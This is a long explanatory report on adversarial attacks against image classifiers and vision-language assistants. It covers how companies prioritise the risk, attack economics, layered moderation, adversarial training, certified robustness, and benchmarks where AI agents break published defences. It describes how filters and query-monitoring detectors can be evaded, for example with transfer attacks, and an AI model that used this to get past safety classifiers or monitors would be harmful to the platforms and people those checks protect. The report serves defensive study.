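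Drivers who want to avoid tolls and speed cameras have simpler options than adversarial patterns. They can bend the number plate, cover it with dirt or fit a reflective sheet meant to wash out the camera's picture. These methods hide the plate, so the software has nothing to misread. A printed adversarial pattern would exploit the learned model by making the software read a different number while leaving the real one legible to a police officer. The law often treats hiding a plate and fooling the software alike. Since October 2025, for example, Florida has banned attaching any material to a plate that interferes with a camera's ability to record its details. A conviction under such a law doesn't by itself show that anyone has used an adversarial pattern.

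Military deception is far older than computer vision. The inflatable tanks of the Second World War were meant to fool people studying aerial photographs, and a camouflage net hides a vehicle from both people and models. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. A person can still recognise it easily. If the tyres were meant to fool such models, a government was using something close to an adversarial patch, though there is no sign that the arrangement was optimised. But the tyres may have been meant to protect the aircraft from drones, or to confuse missiles that compare their view with a stored picture of the target, which need not involve a learned model.

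### Cheaper methods, or attacks nobody noticed?

One explanation for the small number of recorded attacks is that attackers have no reason to compute an adversarial input while blurring a logo still works. The phishing pages and the advertisements both fit this explanation, and many companies have set their priorities by the same reasoning. The two text attacks from 2026 also fit, because they show that criminals will design an input to manipulate a model when they only have to type a sentence.

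A contest in 2021 gives a more detailed picture of what attackers find cheap. The organisers gave contestants the code of ten phishing pages and asked them to change it so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. Each detector returned an exact probability, which is ideal for an automated search. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the records of the four teams that evaded every detector with every page:

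| Place | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, last submission on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Mostly automated, probably little human work |

The winners had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries. The number of queries counted towards the ranking, so when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred, they dropped the plan and relied on their knowledge of web code instead. The fourth team chose automation and probably saved a lot of time. Expert guesswork can therefore take longer than automation, but it suited people who had to limit their queries, as a spammer might if failed uploads could lead to losing an account. The contest was about code rather than pictures, but the same trade-off applies.

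The argument that these attacks take too much effort has also weakened since 2022. In *Laundering AI Authority*, Zhang and colleagues used decade-old techniques available to anyone, so lack of a method no longer explains why so few cases have been recorded.

The other explanation is that such attacks happen and go unnoticed. This is less plausible for identity fraud, because a tax office eventually discovers that money is missing, and investigators can then examine the phone. If computed perturbations were common in identity fraud, some would probably have come to light. But a shopper who buys a cheap watch because an assistant misidentified it as a better one has no reason to suspect the picture, and a moderation filter that lets an image through doesn't record that it should have blocked it. We would therefore expect no record of attacks on shopping assistants or moderation filters, whether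 or not such attacks happen.

Even when somebody notices an attack, it may look like an accident. In the two vehicle cases in the 2022 survey, the engineers saw a dangerous recognition error but couldn't tell whether anyone had caused it on purpose. A car's log might show that the car missed a sign, but any sticker that caused the error may be gone by the time someone investigates.

The explanation that attackers have cheaper methods is therefore well supported for phishing and probably right for identity fraud. For pictures that people upload to shops, platforms and assistants, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

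A platform could look for such attacks fairly simply by having people review a random sample of the images its filter confidently allowed, instead of only the uncertain ones. If the sample contained forbidden pictures with added noise, analysts could replace that noise with random noise of the same strength. Random noise usually doesn't fool a filter, so if the filter then caught the picture, whoever made it had probably optimised the original pattern, or at least tried many and kept the best. This test requires the file as it was uploaded, because resizing may have removed the pattern.

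Confidential reports would also help. MITRE has opened a site where companies can privately report attacks on their AI, including manipulated inputs, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. A substantial number of computed perturbations in those reports would show that the public record is misleading, while the same blurred logos and deepfakes that appear in public reports would mean the public record omits little.

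The most telling evidence may come when defenders block the crude tricks. Attackers who had been choosing the easiest method would then need another, and investigators might start to find computed patterns in seized files, or software for making them on criminal markets. If investigators found neither, and the forbidden pictures also stopped getting through, it would be hard to argue that many attacks using computed patterns had gone undetected.

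## How do companies treat the risk, and are they right to give it low priority?

Most companies in the published studies did little or nothing about adversarial weaknesses, often because it was nobody's job to think about them. Giving these weaknesses low priority can still be reasonable where attackers have easier methods and must get past several other checks. It is harder to justify for AI shopping assistants, because an attacker needs only a picture and most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

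### What practitioners have said

Nearly everything known about companies' attitudes comes from studies made between 2020 and 2023, before AI assistants that read pictures were in wide use. In the first, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues from Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, mostly in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. They questioned the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each one. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried far more about targeted phishing and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

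The interviewers also asked which attack would affect each organisation most. Poisoning got ten votes, adversarial examples got two, and adversarial examples in the physical world got none, perhaps because none of the organisations made products like cars or drones. Some respondents assumed others had already dealt with the danger. Many security analysts expected popular machine-learning libraries to resist such attacks by default, and one organisation that rented its models expected the provider to make them robust.

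For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and had them draw their systems. Two large multinationals refused to take part after internal risk assessments, so the sample covers only companies with fewer than 200 employees. Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems, for example by starting a sentence about evasion and ending it with cryptographic keys. But they described whole workflows with several components, whereas most researchers were still attacking single models.

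In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked the 139 people in their survey for their most pressing security challenge before naming any attack. Evasion was mentioned three times, and ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times. About half thought an attack on their AI within a year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise the survey's general consensus as "Why do so?", but opinion was more divided than that suggests. When the survey described evasion, 54 people explained why it was relevant to them and 49 why it wasn't. The most common reasons for dismissing it were that an attacker couldn't reach the model's inputs (11 replies), that it didn't apply to their use (10) and that nobody would be motivated to try (7). Those can be sound judgements about a threat model. Five other replies dismissed evasion for reasons related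 to training data, which an evasion attack doesn't alter.

The best evidence on why companies do so little comes from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through a freelancing website and interviewed them for 80 minutes on average. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning. Only one had ever implemented a defence, and none monitored their models for attacks. Employers and clients hadn't asked for defences or monitoring, and the security staff who might have raised the issue usually worked separately from the people building the models.

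One participant's company let customers send data to its models over the internet. The participant thought an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to use an adversarial example, but a customer could have sent one. Among others who had considered the costs, one thought a company would need three or four specialists, at millions of dollars a year, and another said a bank wouldn't accept a less accurate model because it would lose money. The main exception was a data scientist in military intelligence, who said the team saw such attacks all the time.

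The newest and smallest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals online and had 15 students try two hacking exercises. Of the eight professionals who had experience with neural networks, five thought poisoned training data best described the likely attack, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering of the model. Poisoning had also come first in 2020. The team recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference, so even this study may not show what companies think of today's assistants. The students' exercises were about training a text model and poisoning a chatbot, so they have little bearing on vision.

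Few people in any of these samples are known to work with images:

| Study | Sample | Known to work with images |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 28 organisations | None identified |
| Bieringer and colleagues, 2021 | 15 people | 2 |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 people | About 8 |
| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | 21 people | At least 2 |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | 12 professionals | 7 had used convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition |

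The studies therefore show that companies in general gave attacks on models low priority, but they provide little evidence about companies that sell vision products. They also can't show that the low priority was correct. Most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had never weighed the risk. In the 2022 survey, the 40 people who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about each of the real attacks than the other 99, and reported more protective measures. That could mean that people worry less when they don't know about the subject, or that people who already worry are the ones who read about it.

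### The economic argument

A company that had weighed the risk might still give it low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that economics drives both attack and defence. Security measures cost money and can rarely make an attack impossible, but they can make it cost more than it brings in. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, applied this reasoning to adversarial examples in a July 2022 online discussion that they quote. In his view, the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable signature, not computing the example itself. He asked "why prioritize this one?" when many attacks that were more common already got past detection.

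Some invented figures show how an attacker might choose. Suppose a crudely distorted picture costs a spammer one cent to make and gets through a filter 5% of the time, while a computed one costs a dollar and gets through 60% of the time. The spammer cares about

cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success,

which is 20 cents for the crude picture and $1.67 for the computed one. A platform that blocks only computed pictures gains nothing, because the spammer wasn't going to use them. But if the platform improves its filter until only 0.5% of crude pictures get through, each success costs $2 and the computed picture becomes the cheaper option. Companies should therefore deal with crude attacks first, as the blurred logos on real phishing pages also suggest. The better they do it, the more attractive the computed attack becomes.

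### Facebook's four layers

An attacker may also have to do much more than fool a model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook screens out abuse, using the example of a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link.

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, including those that only read pages without logging in.
2. To post anything, the spammer needs an account or a stolen access token, a digital key that lets a program act for a user. The access layer checks whether the spammer obtained it legitimately.
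3. The activity layer compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, such as whom it contacts, what it does and how fast.
4. Only the application layer judges whether the picture itself breaks the rules.

The layers share their results, so an account that looks suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block, may get a lower limit on its activity. Facebook can then ban the account, remove the picture, test whether the user is human, or wait to see what happens.

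Suppose that each of the first three layers stops 80% of the spam that reaches it and the image classifier stops 90% of the rest. These rates are again invented. If the layers work independently, the share of spam that gets through is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08%.

A perfect adversarial example removes the last factor and raises the spammer's success rate tenfold, to 0.8%. Facebook still stops more than 99% of attempts.

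The result is very different for an ordinary person who posts one forbidden picture. This person isn't a bot, owns a genuine account and behaves normally, so the first three layers have nothing to detect. Only the classifier can block the picture, and a perfect adversarial example raises the chance of success from 10% to 100%. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the last layer to be like this, small in scale and posted by real users. Facebook's layers are therefore a good reason not to worry much about adversarial spam, but they offer little protection against a single harmful picture.

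### Attackers who would already be inside

Many published attacks assume an attacker who could do worse things more easily. The main example in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* is a 2023 attack on software that looks for hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who has full knowledge of the detection model and knows much of the hospital's access log. Even in the weaker version, the attacker knows 30% of a week's accesses, or about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would witness about 140 in a week. Collecting the rest would take help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the detector altogether. The same objection applies to an attack on a vision model if the attacker starts with a copy of the company's private files.

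The paper also argues that attackers are easy to spot while they prepare, because they send many nearly identical queries. In one experiment, the researchers attacked a small image classifier 100 times with a method that needs only the model's confidence scores. Every attack succeeded, after 63 queries on average. When they added a detector that compares each query with the previous 50, only 24 succeeded before it raised an alarm. The detector raised no false alarms on 117,577 photographs of landmarks. Attackers can hide their queries among harmless ones, but they must then send more queries and guess how many past queries the detector checks.

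This is a strong argument against worrying about query attacks on a monitored service. It doesn't extend to transfer attacks, although the paper calls reconnaissance a necessary step for all evasion attacks. The paper concedes that an attacker could use innocent-looking queries to train a copy of the model and then attack the copy offline. The more recent attacks on AI assistants don't require those queries, because Zhang and colleagues prepared their altered pictures on public encoders. A monitoring system would detect nothing unusual before the finished picture arrived.

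### What this leaves out

Much of the protection described so far depends on what attackers don't know, such as which layer blocked them or how the model works. Many researchers object to relying on this secrecy and want companies to test their models against a fully informed attacker. Companies can also give secrets away without noticing. Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its spam model's outputs to the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent it a large number of emails, trained a copy of the model on the outputs, and used the copy to design messages that would evade the original. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reviews this case among others. Secrecy is still worth keeping because it makes attacks slower and more expensive, but a company that relies on it needs a plan for when attackers learn its secrets.

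Attacks also become cheaper. The tool that Berlin described is expensive to build, but attackers need to build it only once. If it costs $100,000 and 10,000 spammers share it, each pays $10. Anyone can already compute a basic adversarial example with a single command in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the free library used in the monitoring experiment. However, defenders can study a shared tool's output and learn to recognise it, which is presumably why Berlin stressed variety.

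How many systems could an attacker reach at all? For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about the access that outsiders had to their AI systems. About 25 of them worked for carmakers or their suppliers. Only 4.1% reported the kind of access needed for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% reported enough for a black-box one. They also gave the number of queries an outsider could send:

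| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.5% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

An evasion attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could target the 28.8% of systems in the sample that allow at least 100. It might also work on some of the 15.6% that allow fewer, so it could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the sample. Grosse and colleagues calculate the lower figure for model stealing, which also relies on queries, but the same calculation applies to evasion. Among the people who answered, the range is about 36% to 55%.

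An attacker could try to attack these systems, but many of them might resist. Of the 11 query attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, only two needed fewer than 100 queries. Most of the systems also probably don't process photographs. About 53% of the respondents reported at most 1,000 input values per example, while a small colour photograph has 150,528. An attacker's advantage generally grows with the number of input values.

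For a transfer attack, however, the upper figure applies, because the attacker only has to submit the finished input once. Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no measurable effect on how much access their systems gave outsiders. Companies probably decide how much access to give for business reasons, since a product that customers can't send anything to is hard to sell.

### Four uses compared

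The economic argument also omits harm that companies don't pay for. A company compares the cost of a defence with its own expected losses, which include harm to other people only if lawsuits, regulators or lost customers make the company pay for it. Whether companies are right to give the risk low priority therefore depends on who gets hurt as well as on what an attacker can gain.

Attackers have little financial reason to make a stranger's car miss a stop sign. Someone who wants to cause a crash can steal the sign or put a bag over it. A sticker's main advantage is that drivers still see the sign, so they may not report anything wrong. Passengers and other road users bear the harm, though the carmaker may share it through recalls and lawsuits. Stickers hid the sign in only two of 30 combinations on commercial cars, so a carmaker whose system only displays signs on the dashboard can reasonably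 give this low priority. False signs deserve more attention in cars that slow down or brake in response to them. The images made by Ma and colleagues fooled two production vehicles 97% of the time, and one successful design could work on every car of the same model. A driverless car also has no driver to overrule the mistake.

Whether a platform is right to give adversarial attacks on its upload filter low priority depends on the attacker. Spammers make money from volume, and a platform will stop more of them by catching fake accounts and crude distortions than by resisting computed noise. A person who posts intimate pictures of a former partner needs to succeed only once, and Facebook's first three layers would do little to stop them. The victim bears almost all of that harm, so a platform that sets its priorities by its own losses will spend too little on this case, even if it is right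 about spam.

A traveller who tries to pass as someone else at a border gate may gain a great deal from one success but has almost no chance to practise. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* criticises attacks that treat a failed query as no worse than a successful one. Even versions designed to avoid failures still need a few hundred of them, and at a gate the first failure may bring over a guard. A transfer attack avoids the practice, but the disguise would have to work on the gate's own camera without looking odd to the guard. Travelling on the passport of someone who looks similar is simpler. The state runs the gate and suffers much of the damage if it fails, so it has good reason to pay for protection. Giving computed patterns low priority seems right here.

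A bank that checks faces through customers' phones can't rely on the same reasoning, because a fraudster may be able to practise. The app in the Chinese tax fraud apparently let the fraudsters try as often as they liked. The bank would therefore benefit from limiting attempts, as well as checking that the video comes from a real camera.

Giving this risk low priority is hardest to justify for a shopping assistant. A dishonest seller profits from every extra sale and can prepare an altered product picture without contacting the assistant. Simpler tricks, such as invented reviews and false descriptions, are probably still more common. But shoppers and marketplace staff can read a false description, while they may see nothing wrong with an altered picture. The buyer and honest competitors lose money, and if the product is a medicine, the buyer could be injured. The company behind the assistant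 loses only if customers notice and stop trusting the assistant.

It may also be unclear who should act. One company may train the model, another may run the assistant and a third may own the marketplace that accepted the picture. Each could assume another has dealt with the problem, just as the organisation in 2020 expected its provider to supply robust models. Mink and colleagues found models without defences even when everyone responsible worked for the same company.

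## Which research agendas aim to reduce the weakness?

Researchers are trying to make models harder to fool, to prove that attacks below a certain size can't succeed, to build products that stay safe when a model is fooled, and to test systems more realistically. The first two agendas have produced the clearest quantitative results, but almost entirely on benchmarks. The other two are closer to products but have produced fewer results so far.

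### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains a model on pictures that an attack has already altered. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in S ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging permitted change δ. The outer minimum is the developer's search for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after that change, and E is the average over the training pictures. The two searches alternate. For each batch of pictures, the software typically runs ten steps of projected gradient descent within a budget of 8/255, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. It attacks the next batch using the adjusted model, so the attacks adapt as the model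 changes. With ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

Defences that require less computation have a poor record. Many try to clean images before classification or to detect and reject altered ones. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Often the defence had only hidden the gradient, for instance by adding a rounding step that gives the attacker no direction to follow. The attack fails in the original tests but works again once the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation.

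To make such failures easier to spot, the public leaderboard RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Its most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and allows attacks to change each color value in a pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Model | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
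| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best entry from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Four published defences on the same leaderboard score below 2% under attack. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One 2024 model scored 75.28% against it, which would have ranked first, but an attack adapted to the model's design lowered the score to 73.10%.

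Adversarial training has worked on this benchmark, but progress is slowing. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computing power improves robustness less than it improves ordinary accuracy. The leading 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, needed 300 million synthetic images, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Its developers measured how robustness changes with model size and the amount and quality of data, and predict that it will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. That is up to a billion times the computation their best model used. A forecast over such a large range could easily be wrong, and it assumes that nobody finds a better method.

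Part of the ceiling comes from the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that the attack changes about 10% of all test pictures so much that the original label no longer fits. A model that labeled these pictures as people do would be marked wrong. The study was small, but if the estimate is right, a score of 100% is neither possible nor desirable.

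Scores are lower on harder tests. With 100 classes instead of ten, the top model on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of ordinary pictures correctly and 42.66% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, classifies 78.80% of ordinary pictures correctly and 62.12% under attack, with an attack budget of only 4/255.

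### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on adversarial training rarely report what the same network would have achieved without it, so Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The best ordinary ImageNet model classifies 91.00% of images correctly, 12.2 percentage points more than the most robust one. Some of that difference comes from better network designs. Among models of the same design, the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average difference was 7.9 points for the models with an exact match.

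Whether a company should accept that loss depends on how many of its inputs are attacks. Suppose that a share q of the pictures are adversarial, that an ordinary model gets all of those wrong, and that every error costs the same. Adversarial training then reduces the number of errors only if

q · r > (1 − q) · c,

where r is the robust model's accuracy under attack and c is the accuracy it loses on ordinary pictures. With Bunzel's ImageNet averages, r is 46.7% and c is 8.5 points, so attacks would have to make up more than 15% of all pictures. Few products are likely to see that many. But if an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 0.18%, or one picture in 550. Adversarial training therefore makes little sense for sorting holiday photos and might make sense for checking identity documents, provided that attackers really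 use small pixel changes there.

That condition matters because the training covers only the changes in S. Training against faint noise doesn't expose a model to bright stickers, blurred logos or printed commands, and it may even make the model worse at handling harmless variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP encoders with versions made robust to attack, and the robust versions did worse in most tests with natural changes to the pictures.

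### Robust encoders for assistants

For AI assistants, adversarial training is most naturally applied to the encoder, since the most successful attacks change the vectors it computes. Most earlier attempts took a finished CLIP model and trained it briefly on attacked ImageNet pictures. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead used attacks from the start of CLIP's training. It altered each picture to make the model match it with the wrong caption, and trained the model to match it with the right one anyway. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, also became more robust when it used this encoder.

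More data also seems to help. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared encoders adversarially trained on pictures and captions from the web with encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. The web-trained encoders were consistently more robust at recognising things without task-specific training. However, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) explains that adversarial training is hard to scale up because it generates new attacks throughout training, and encoders for assistants are already expensive to train.

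Work on robust encoders is the part of the agenda closest to a product people use, but the evidence comes from open research models. Attacks still worked on the leading assistants' models in August 2026, so if the companies behind them have adopted robust encoders, the protection isn't strong enough to stop those attacks.

### Proving that an attack can't succeed

A certificate is a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the system's answer. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, while a benchmark score covers only the attacks in the benchmark.

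The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each one, classifies them all and returns the most common label. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines it, the smoothed classifier g built from a network f is

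g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is largest,

where η is noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. The vote can therefore change only a little.

This argument gives an exact limit. If the leading label gets a share pA of the votes and the runner-up gets pB, the answer cannot change as long as the total size of the attacker's change is below

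R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, whereas the usual perturbation budget limits each value separately.

With noise of 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

At that distance, the worst possible attack would reduce the leading label's share from 90% to exactly 50%.

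Now compare this with an ordinary attack that changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 8/255. Its total size is

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2,

about 19 times the certified radius. The certificate doesn't cover this attack, although it also doesn't show that the attack would succeed. Spread evenly over the picture, a total of 0.64 allows a change of only 0.4 brightness steps per value, less than an image file can store. Alternatively, the attacker could change about 417 of the 150,528 values by the full 8/255 and leave the rest alone.

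Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. To certify a radius of 12.2 with the same vote shares, σ would have to be about 9.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no network could recognise anything in such a picture. Using more noisy copies doesn't help much either. If 100,000 copies all got the same label, we could be 99.9% confident that that label's true share was at least 0.99993. With σ at 0.5, that certifies a radius of only about 1.9, and the network has to run 100,000 times for one picture.

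Other methods directly prove robustness to a change in every pixel value, but the models they produce have been much less accurate. A 2020 model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. It scores 32.64% under actual attack, so the proof is almost as tight as it could be. But the model classifies only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly, less than half the score of a normally trained one.

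Attackers can use certificates too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* applies the smoothing procedure around an altered picture to prove that every picture within a certain distance of it also gets the wrong label. The proof applies to the smoothed classifier, but an attacker would want the same assurance about an image that a website will compress.

Research on this agenda currently focuses on benchmarks. It would suit a product in which an attacker can make only small changes to the input and a wrong answer would have severe consequences, but few attacks seen in practice are limited to such changes.

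### Protecting the whole system

A product can be safe even if its model is vulnerable. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) point out in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* that ordinary security measures, such as controlling who may send inputs to the model, can compensate for the model's weakness, but that these measures cost money or make the system less useful.

A second sensor is the obvious measure for a car, but its effect depends on how the car combines the two results. Suppose an attack fools the camera half the time and the laser scanner 10% of the time, and that these failures are independent. The numbers are invented, but they show the choice a manufacturer faces:

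| The car brakes if | Real obstacle stays hidden | False obstacle causes braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects an obstacle | 5% | 55% |
| Both sensors detect an obstacle | 55% | 5% |

The rule that protects against hidden obstacles also makes fake obstacles more effective. Manufacturers can reduce this trade-off by weighing the confidence of each sensor's detections, but they can't eliminate it. The sensors may fail together, because an attacker can target both at the same time. A laser scanner can't read the number on a speed limit sign, so a map would have to be the second source for speed limits.

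Checks over time involve the same choice. Storing the signs a car has detected makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign but easier to create a false one. Requiring a sign to appear in many consecutive frames would make false signs harder to create but delay the car's reaction to real ones.

A product can check where an uploaded picture came from. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the picture, and changing even one pixel afterwards breaks the match. This would expose a news photograph that somebody altered after publication, however faint the noise. It wouldn't stop a dishonest seller, who is the legitimate source of the product picture and can sign the altered version. Nor would it detect a sticker on a real sign, because the camera records the scene faithfully. Many ordinary pictures have no such record, so a platform can't reject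 every file without one. But in a face check, the bank controls the app and can require proof that the video came from the phone's camera.

The remaining option is to limit the harm a wrong answer can cause. A car can display a sign without braking for it, and a shopping assistant can recommend a watch without being allowed to buy it. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't present the answers of vision-language models as authoritative while their robustness remains unsolved. Asking users to confirm an action offers little protection if they trust the assistant, because they will probably agree. Comparing the picture with other information would be more useful. If the assistant identifies a $10,000 Rolex but the listing describes an unbranded watch for $50, the mismatch reveals a problem, whether the cause is an attack, a counterfeit or a typing error.

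These measures are designed for products, and some are already in use, such as the four layers at Facebook. They are harder to compare than robust models because no leaderboard exists for whole systems, and a company that published exactly how its checks work would also help attackers.

### More realistic threat models

Better tests don't make any system safer by themselves, but they show which defences are worth paying for. Apruzzese and colleagues end their comparison of research and practice with four positions on how the field should change:

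1. Threat models should describe the whole system. Instead of stating only whether the attacker knows the model's parameters, a study of road signs would say whether the attacker can rent the same car and what its dashboard reveals.
2. Threat models should include costs, for the attacker as well as the defender. An attack that takes a specialist three months is a different threat from one that takes an afternoon.
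3. Companies and universities should work together, since outsiders can't study systems they have no access to.
4. Researchers should release their code in a "just culture". The term comes from fields such as aviation, where people can report honest mistakes without being punished for them. Researchers may be more willing to publish imperfect code if others treat its errors the same way.

The road sign tests on four commercial cars followed the first position. The researchers had to rebuild all three attacks before testing them, which shows why the fourth position matters.

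Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had similar trouble even with published code. They wanted to know how a security analyst would estimate the risk of a physical attack, defined as its likelihood multiplied by its impact. To judge the likelihood, they tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, an attack that designs patches for road signs, under white-box conditions. They chose it because it was the most advanced such attack with usable code and documentation.

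Reproducing the attack required fixing technical problems in the code and looking up settings that the paper didn't mention. The reproduced attack succeeded on 75.37% of the simulated views of each sign, close to the original 77.53%. But the attack had been optimised for one particular set of rotations, distortions and lighting changes, and its success rate fell to 54.97% on a different set. In a further experiment, a change of perspective alone lowered the rate from 70% to 23%. Combining that change with a slightly rotated patch and changes in colour and brightness lowered it to between 7% and 18%.

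Hamon and Junklewitz also printed patches on ordinary paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting made little difference, but slightly changing the camera's angle could determine whether the attack worked. They concluded that such attacks aren't practical on real roads without a lot of skill and time.

That was a fair assessment of one attack on one research model in 2023. It shouldn't be extended to every sign attack today, since false signs later worked reliably on two production cars. The study's method is its lasting value, because readers can learn little from a single success rate until someone has varied the angle, the printer and the placement of the patch.

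Even standard testing software can mislead. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) tested 102 attacks on nine networks and found that the same attack can perform very differently depending on who programmed it. APGD, one of the strongest attacks, was optimal or nearly so in its original version and in one software library, but did drastically worse in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A company that tested its model with the toolbox's version could wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

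### Can AI agents break the defences?

Testing whether a published defence works has usually taken an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether an AI agent can do it. Its developers started with 612,495 papers from a ten-year period and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe a defence against adversarial examples. They narrowed these by hand to 211 that had public code and differed enough from each other. Most of that code wouldn't run after a few hours of work, often because it relied on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course that Google had published for students.

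The agent gets the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change each one, and has to return altered versions that fool the defended model. A defence counts as broken if the model's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the model to run, makes it possible to compute gradients through every part of the defence, tries a single step of the fast gradient sign method, and then extends the attack to many steps.

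Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the March 2025 version of the benchmark, completed the first step, running the defence, for 31 of the 51 real defences. It completed the second step for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of the 40 defences that survived did so because the agent couldn't run them properly. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. A low score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the defences are strong.

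Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, reported higher scores that July:

| Agent | Student exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March version) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, which used tidy code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Such exercises can therefore miss large differences in practical skill.

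These scores are out of date, because agents have become far better at long programming tasks since mid-2025. Researchers have also begun to use agents to invent attacks, in addition to applying known ones. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) report in *Claudini* that an automated research agent discovered attack algorithms for language models that outperform earlier ones.

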